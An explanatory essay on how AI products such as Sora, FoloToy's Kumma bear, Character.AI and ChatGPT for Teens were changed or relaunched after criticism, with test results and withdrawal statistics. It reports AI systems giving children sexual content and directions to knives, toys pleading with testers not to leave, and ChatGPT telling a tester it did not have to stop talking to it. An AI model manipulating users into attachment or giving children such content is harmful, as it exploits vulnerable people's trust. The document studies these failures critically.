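Encryption and the opt-in dealt with most of the original complaint, and users gave up little. But only the computer's owner opts in. If a friend sends the owner a message set to disappear after an hour, Recall can keep a picture of it without the friend's consent. In May 2025, the messaging service Signal responded by blocking screenshots in its Windows app by default, using a setting designed to stop people from copying films. This harm can also be mitigated, because Recall is still useful without other people's private messages, but Microsoft left that work to Signal.

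### Sora and the faces of the dead

OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025. Users could generate short videos with sound from typed descriptions and share them in a feed. Anyone who wanted to appear in videos recorded their face and voice and chose who else could use them, so Sora began with the kind of opt-in that Muse Image lacked. But OpenAI exempted historical figures from this requirement, and users soon made mocking videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities. Some living people, including the actor Bryan Cranston, also appeared without opting in.

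In October, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same. This was an opt-out, so families had to discover the videos before they could object. Later that month, OpenAI announced stronger protection against copying living people's faces and voices, in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

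Outside tests give little evidence of whether these changes worked. The detection company Reality Defender said it had bypassed Sora's identity check within 24 hours by using public footage of well-known people, but it did so at about the time OpenAI was changing the rules. On 23 October, Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews technology for families, rated Sora an unacceptable risk to teenagers and found its guardrails less robust than ChatGPT's. Neither test measured how often the app copied real people before and after the changes.

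In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the app. Press reports linked the decision to computing costs and a shift towards other products, so the closure isn't evidence that the safeguards failed.

### A talking bear that improved

Kumma is a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. On 13 November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of three AI toys in *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025). The bear had held sexually explicit conversations and explained where to find knives, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. PIRG's testers, quoted by FlowingData (2025), found that one toy brought up sexual ideas they had not mentioned.

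FoloToy stopped selling Kumma. Its own account, *Building AI Toys for Families*, stresses that no regulator had required this. But FoloToy was under other pressure, because OpenAI had suspended the company for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports. FoloToy tightened its rules on topics and sent new safeguards to the toys through its cloud service. It put the bear back on sale after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", quoted in Futurism's *Bear Market* (2025).

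Kumma did improve, although a week is a short time to make a children's product safe. PIRG tested the bear again and found it "better behaved". *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reported in December that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. Because PIRG had no reason to flatter the company, this is the clearest success among the relaunches described here.

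The fix was relatively easy because parents had never wanted the bear to talk about sex. FoloToy could also block whole topics, such as knives, because a toy for four-year-olds is almost as useful without them. The same block would make a general chatbot much less useful to cooks.

The bear gets its answers through the internet, so one update can also repair every bear already sold, which is impossible with a toy whose eyes come off. A later update could undo the repair overnight, so the December result may not apply to a bear bought a year later.

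One company's repair also did not help anyone who bought another brand. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and two failed in much the same way as Kumma had, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One of them, a $120 panda, gave researchers a "detailed 10-point list" of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a brief test might pass a toy that fails after an hour of play.

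Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that on 3 December consumer advocates urged American states to ban the sale of AI toys. Improving what the toys talk about, as happened with Kumma, doesn't address the worry that children will become too attached to a toy that talks back. If content were the only objection, Kumma's improvement would support a narrower rule, such as an independent test of long conversations before a toy goes on sale and after each major update. The National (2025) reports that PIRG itself saw potential benefits in chatbots that give children personalised help with learning.

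### Character.AI stops open-ended chat for minors

Critics had raised the same worry about chatbots for older children. In 2025 Common Sense Media assessed companion apps, including Character.AI. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* quotes Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, as saying that such apps "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency". Parents, including the mother in *Garcia*, also sued Character.AI.

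In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and offered them other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The announcement mentioned regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when content filters work perfectly. The company removed the capability for one group of customers instead of adding another filter. It said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it lost much less than it would have by ending such chats for everyone.

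The change depends on knowing which users are under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside verification tools. An outsider can check whether an account registered to a 15-year-old still offers the old chats, but can't easily find out how many 15-year-olds have registered as adults.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept open-ended chat available to teenagers but changed how ChatGPT treats them. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, when it was already facing a lawsuit from the family of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. One defender of the launch, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), argued that teenagers need "safe spaces"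 to try the technology.

Common Sense Media's research arm had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, and it repeated the tests after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from each period. Most of the other relaunches have no such comparison. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and identified five main failures:

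- **Parental alerts.** Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in crisis. They discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert.
- **Crisis support.** The chatbot gave no hotline, professional or medical resource in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that it should.
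- **Friend-like talk.** When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had given the same reply before the launch.
- **Homework.** Parents can set hours in which new chats begin in a tutoring mode. A teenager can leave the mode by deleting the tag "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment in the test.
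- **Age prediction.** Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

Several safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't provide methods of self-harm. The institute's clinicians judged that many of its answers to teenagers in crisis were sound, and some were better than before. This table compares its answers to 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

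| What the answer did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six answers and could easily be chance. The other changes are larger than chance would usually produce. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new teen features may not be the cause.

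The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression but rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about drugs and alcohol. The chatbot gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that didn't need any. Teenagers who see a hotline number under every answer may stop noticing it.

### OpenAI's reply

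OpenAI objected in particular to the testing of the alerts. Parent and teen accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and the company told NPR that the testers hadn't waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less, but it stood by its conclusion.

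It would help to know how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were only five, and alerts had a better than 45% chance of working on each, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of seeing no alerts. Even alerts that worked 45% of the time would be too unreliable for a parent to depend on. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the three-hour wait only after the institute had shown it the draft. Before then, a parent who linked the accounts because of a crisis that evening would have had no way of knowing about the wait.

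Longer-running accounts did produce four alerts. Before the launch, one alert reached the parent three hours after the first serious disclosure and another after three days. After the launch, two more arrived within the hour, which suggests the system had become faster. The institute thinks alerts depend more on an account's history than on a message's severity. The pattern fits this explanation, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

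OpenAI's answer on age prediction is stronger. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's statement that it uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, with some added protections in the meantime. The institute ran its adult-registered accounts for seven days, so it may have stopped too early. Still, two weeks is a long time to wait for a decision when a 13-year-old has already given their age.

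The two sides disagree about what the homework feature is for. OpenAI confirmed that it deliberately lets teenagers leave the tutoring mode, a choice it made after consulting teenagers and education experts. A parent who expects "Study Hours" to keep a child in that mode will be disappointed, but a 17-year-old who needs to check one date for an essay may be grateful. OpenAI also said its larger data showed that under-18s were seeing hotline information more often. Given the results for depression and attention deficit disorder, that could be true even if the teenagers who need the information were seeing it less often.

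Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It had also joined OpenAI in backing a measure to limit minors' use of companion chatbots, which it called the strongest of its kind in the country. These ties might have encouraged Common Sense Media to rate the product leniently, so they are no reason to dismiss its harsh rating.

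The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the features work. Of a developer's six choices, this is withholding for now rather than abandoning the concept. The ban would depend on the age check, which the institute found unreliable. A teenager who registered as an adult would lose the teen protections that do work, such as the extra limits on role-play.

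Reliable alerts seem achievable. The institute found that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. In May, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) had rated one of five such apps unacceptable and described a safer design. Phoning parents by mistake is a bigger problem for a service with a billion users than for an app that serves only teenagers in distress, but OpenAI could accept more false alarms for teenagers' accounts alone.

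### Is attachment a fault or the purpose?

Missed alerts are plainly faults, since nobody wants them. Emotional attachment is harder to classify because many customers enjoy it. Children also love teddy bears that don't talk, and most people would think it odd to call that a defect. The harm begins when a child depends on the product so much that it replaces friends and family, or when the product takes advantage of the child's affection.

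Two of the AI toys PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when the testers said they had to go. Common Sense Media (2026) tested three AI toys and found that all three had design features that create emotional attachment in young children. It advised against AI toys for children aged five and under and urged caution up to age 12.

Friend-like talk looks like a fault in ChatGPT. The chatbot told a tester that its favourite colour was "probably deep blue", but it could explain photosynthesis just as well without claiming to have one. OpenAI's rules bar the model from suggesting that it has personal feelings for a young user, so the company has already decided that it doesn't need this behaviour. The harm can be mitigated, although the institute found no clear improvement after the launch.

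Attachment is much closer to the purpose of a companion app, since its human mannerisms are a large part of why people use it. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors makes sense if the harm to them is inherent in the product, though the lawsuits against the company also gave it reason to act.

Talking toys fall somewhere between the two. A bear could tell a story, say goodnight and switch itself off without begging the child to stay, and many parents would prefer that bear. A company could also run the one-month test suggested for photo editors by removing the pleas and the claims to have feelings from half its toys. If use of those toys collapsed, dependence was probably a large part of the product, and the case for a ban would be much stronger.

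Even then, attachment isn't always harmful. An isolated teenager might practise difficult conversations with a chatbot and then have them with people. A critic who wants companion apps withdrawn for all minors has to show that cases of dependence outnumber or outweigh cases like this. Testers who pose as teenagers can find out what a chatbot says, but neither the toy tests nor the ChatGPT tests followed real children to see how months of use affected them.

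### How often companies give up a system

Most AI systems that cause public trouble stay in use, or at least no one records their withdrawal. In October 2025, for *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Only 143 entries mentioned a suspension, withdrawal or similar step. After excluding systems that came back and cases that didn't involve an AI system, they counted 91 abandonments, about 4% of the total.

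Of those 91 systems, 77 were already in use when their owners abandoned them. Ethical concerns, most often discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the abandonments, while a lack of money, staff or computing power contributed to only four. This is partly because people add entries to the database when a system harms somebody or causes a controversy, so it tends to miss projects that quietly run out of money.

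To find less publicised cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. Participants described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Organisations usually abandoned projects for practical reasons, such as poor data, weak results, a shortage of staff or a change of priorities. Most participants reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. The survey suggests that the public record overstates how often organisations abandon projects for ethical reasons, but it can't show how common each reason is because it was small and its participants volunteered.

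Cost may also persuade managers when ethical objections have not. Stanford researchers withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, but in its public statement the university mentioned only the cost of running it. Estimating what lawsuits, audits and better filters will cost a company may therefore help critics persuade it to drop a product.

Johnson and colleagues, whose research Chappidi and Singh discuss, studied 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They found that public pressure campaigns went through six stages, which they called discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Kumma's case fits most of these stages. PIRG discovered the problem and publicised it, and FoloToy decided to stop sales. The bear was back in the shops soon afterwards, which fits another of the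 researchers' observations, that some abandoned systems are "reincarnated".

Chappidi and Singh found many such returns. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed driving in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept selling the rest. Many of the people surveyed also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects if they had more time or staff. A return can be good, as it was with Kumma, and HireVue's change removed the most doubtful part of its product. Chappidi and Singh suggest that organisations write down in advance the conditions for reviving a project. Outsiders could then check whether anything other than the publicity had changed.

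### Which relaunches get tested

The public record over-represents relaunches that didn't fully fix the original fault, because reporters and campaign groups are most likely to retest a product when people are still complaining about it. If a company fixes a fault completely, the complaints stop, and few editors would publish a story about a photo app that now works properly.

Suppose 100 companies relaunch a product and 70 fix the problem. Testers examine all 30 failures, because people keep complaining, but only five of the successes. Then 30 of the 35 published tests, or 86%, would show a failure, although only 30% of the relaunches had failed. PIRG tested Kumma again partly because it publishes a toy report every year.

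Some failures also go unnoticed. A parent who receives no alert doesn't know there should have been one, and a person whose message sits in somebody else's Recall archive will probably never find out. Products that companies withdraw quickly also leave little to test. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a single day.

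The published tests therefore can't show what share of relaunches succeed. They are better evidence about particular faults, especially when the tester used the same prompts before and after the change. To estimate how often relaunches work, a regulator could list every product that returned to sale and test a random sample. The annual audits that X and xAI accepted in Canada cover only one company's products, but they take place even if nobody has complained.
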